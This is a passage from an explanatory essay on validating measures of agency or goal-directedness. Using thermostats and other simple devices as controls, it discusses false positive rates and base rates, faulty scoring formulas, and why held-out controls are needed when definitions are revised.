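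The shortcut is too rough for very small samples, but the exact formula still works. Orseau and colleagues' test classified all three of its aimless paths as devices. Even if those paths were a random sample of aimless behaviour, the false positive rate could be as high as 63% by that formula.

The controls also have to be independent. Sixty runs of the same thermostat show how consistent the measure is for that thermostat, but they count as only one control when estimating the error rate for regulators in general. The estimate also applies only to systems like the ones in the sample, so testing 60 stones would not give the error rate for thermostats.

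A 5% false positive rate may sound tolerable, but its effect depends on how common agents are. Take a measure that catches 90% of agents and flags 5% of non-agents, and use it on 10,000 systems of which 1% are agents:

- Of the 100 agents, it labels 90 as agents.
- Of the 9,900 non-agents, it labels 495 as agents.

An "agent" verdict is therefore right in 90 of 585 cases, or about 15% of the time. If half the systems were agents, it would be right about 95% of the time.

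A measure can therefore make no errors on 60 controls and still be wrong about most of the systems it labels agents. For 90% of its "agent" labels to be correct when only 1% of systems are agents, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%. Showing a rate that low would take about 3,000 independent controls with no errors. Retesting flagged systems wouldn't help much, because a measure that mistakes a thermostat for an agent will probably do so again.

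### Finding the cause of a high score

When a thermostat gets a high score, as it did on the Bayesian test, the explanation could be a faulty measure, a badly chosen baseline or set of goals, the designer's own goals, or a mistaken intuition about thermostats. More than one of these may apply, and the easiest checks should come first.

A measure is faulty if its score changes when nothing relevant has changed. *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*, a post that proposes several formulas for how well a goal fits a system, includes one for how far the system strays from the best action:

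error = (value of the best action − value of the action taken) / value of the best action

A commenter objected that adding a constant to every value changes the result even though the preferences stay the same. For example, if the best action is worth 1 and the action taken is worth 0, the error is 100%. Adding 9 to both values makes them 10 and 9, which reduces the error to 10%. A device that always did the wrong thing would then look quite goal-directed. A high score for a control that nobody considers an agent, such as a stone or a coin-flipping switch, also suggests that the measure is at fault.

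Sometimes people draw the wrong conclusion from a correct calculation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this as one of four ways explanations of neural networks go wrong, and describes it as measuring a different quantity from the one the claim is about. Treating MEG's top score for the thermostat as evidence of agency would be this kind of mistake.

To check the goals and the baseline, the researcher can keep the same record and change the alternatives. If a stuck heater scores 0 for comfort but the maximum for some other temperature goal, the high score comes from the search over goals. The researcher can also add a simple rule as a competing model. Choi and colleagues include a deliberately poor "noise" model among their candidates and calculate how much of the best model's improvement over noise a simpler model recovers. For the thermostat, the rule "heat when cold" recovers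 100% of the improvement over guessing, so the goal adds nothing to the prediction. If a wall-following table recovered only 30% for the delivery robot, it would be much harder to attribute the robot's high score to a missing alternative.

The designer's goals are harder to isolate. In the room with ten temperature levels, a randomly drawn rule has a one in 512 chance of matching the thermostat's score, so picking the thermostat's rule took about 9 bits of selection. An ordinary thermostat doesn't choose its own rule, so its designer is the obvious source of that selection. Kenton and colleagues can confirm this by comparing what happens when the heater is changed before the thermostat is built and after. Behaviour alone isn't enough to confirm it, because a measure that uses only behaviour has to give the scrap-metal thermostat the same score as the designed one.

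A mistaken intuition should be the last explanation considered for a false positive, because otherwise every failure of a measure could be treated as a discovery about thermostats. Orseau and colleagues suggest comparing their test with human judgements. A blind version would give people unlabelled records from thermostats, animals and trained policies and ask which ones show a purpose. If the judges picked the thermostat's record but changed their minds on learning what had made it, their intuition would be about what the system is made of, not how it behaves. That wouldn't settle the dispute over thermostats, since someone may have good reasons to care about a system's material or where its standards come from, but it would show that they need to defend those reasons.

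### Fresh controls for a revised definition

When a thermostat scores high on an agency measure, the natural response is to add a condition that excludes thermostats. Thermostats then score low by design, so testing the revised measure on them again adds no evidence. Ferreira's rule against bare comparisons with a threshold may be such a condition.

Even a poor definition will pass a fixed set of controls if a researcher tries enough versions. Suppose each version wrongly flags any given control with probability 0.2, independently of the others. One version has an 11% chance of passing ten controls. With ten versions, the chance that at least one passes all ten rises to 68%. A version that passes still has only an 11% chance of passing ten new controls.

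A commenter on *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* explains why such revisions tend to go wrong. If several non-equivalent formulas all look like reasonable versions of the same concept, at least one must be wrong, and the chosen formula is only a proxy. It will probably conflict with intuition in unusual cases, and testing a few familiar controls won't show where.

Researchers can guard against this by dividing the controls in advance, using one group freely while developing the measure and leaving the other untouched until the definition is final. Ideally, somebody else chooses the second group. It should include devices similar to those that caused problems, such as a thermostat with two thresholds, a cistern valve, or the thermostat that weighs discomfort against the cost of electricity. A condition that excludes only the ordinary thermostat will probably fail to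 exclude one of these. Setting the score threshold in advance, as Bots and colleagues recommend epidemiologists do when detecting bias, also prevents researchers from deciding afterwards that 0.3 was a low score.

If the measure fails on the second group and somebody revises it again, the next version needs new controls, because the second group has become part of the measure's development. A computer can supply some of them by searching small tables of rules for the one with the highest score. If the search finds no high-scoring device, that is weak evidence that none exists, because the search can fail. When *From Prediction to Self* trained a policy directly to increase its agency gain, the policy settled on a nearly constant action and the gain fell towards zero.

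The held-out group should also include positive controls. Each condition added to the definition makes it easier to exclude regulators, but it may also exclude bacteria, insects or trained policies that the original definition classified correctly.
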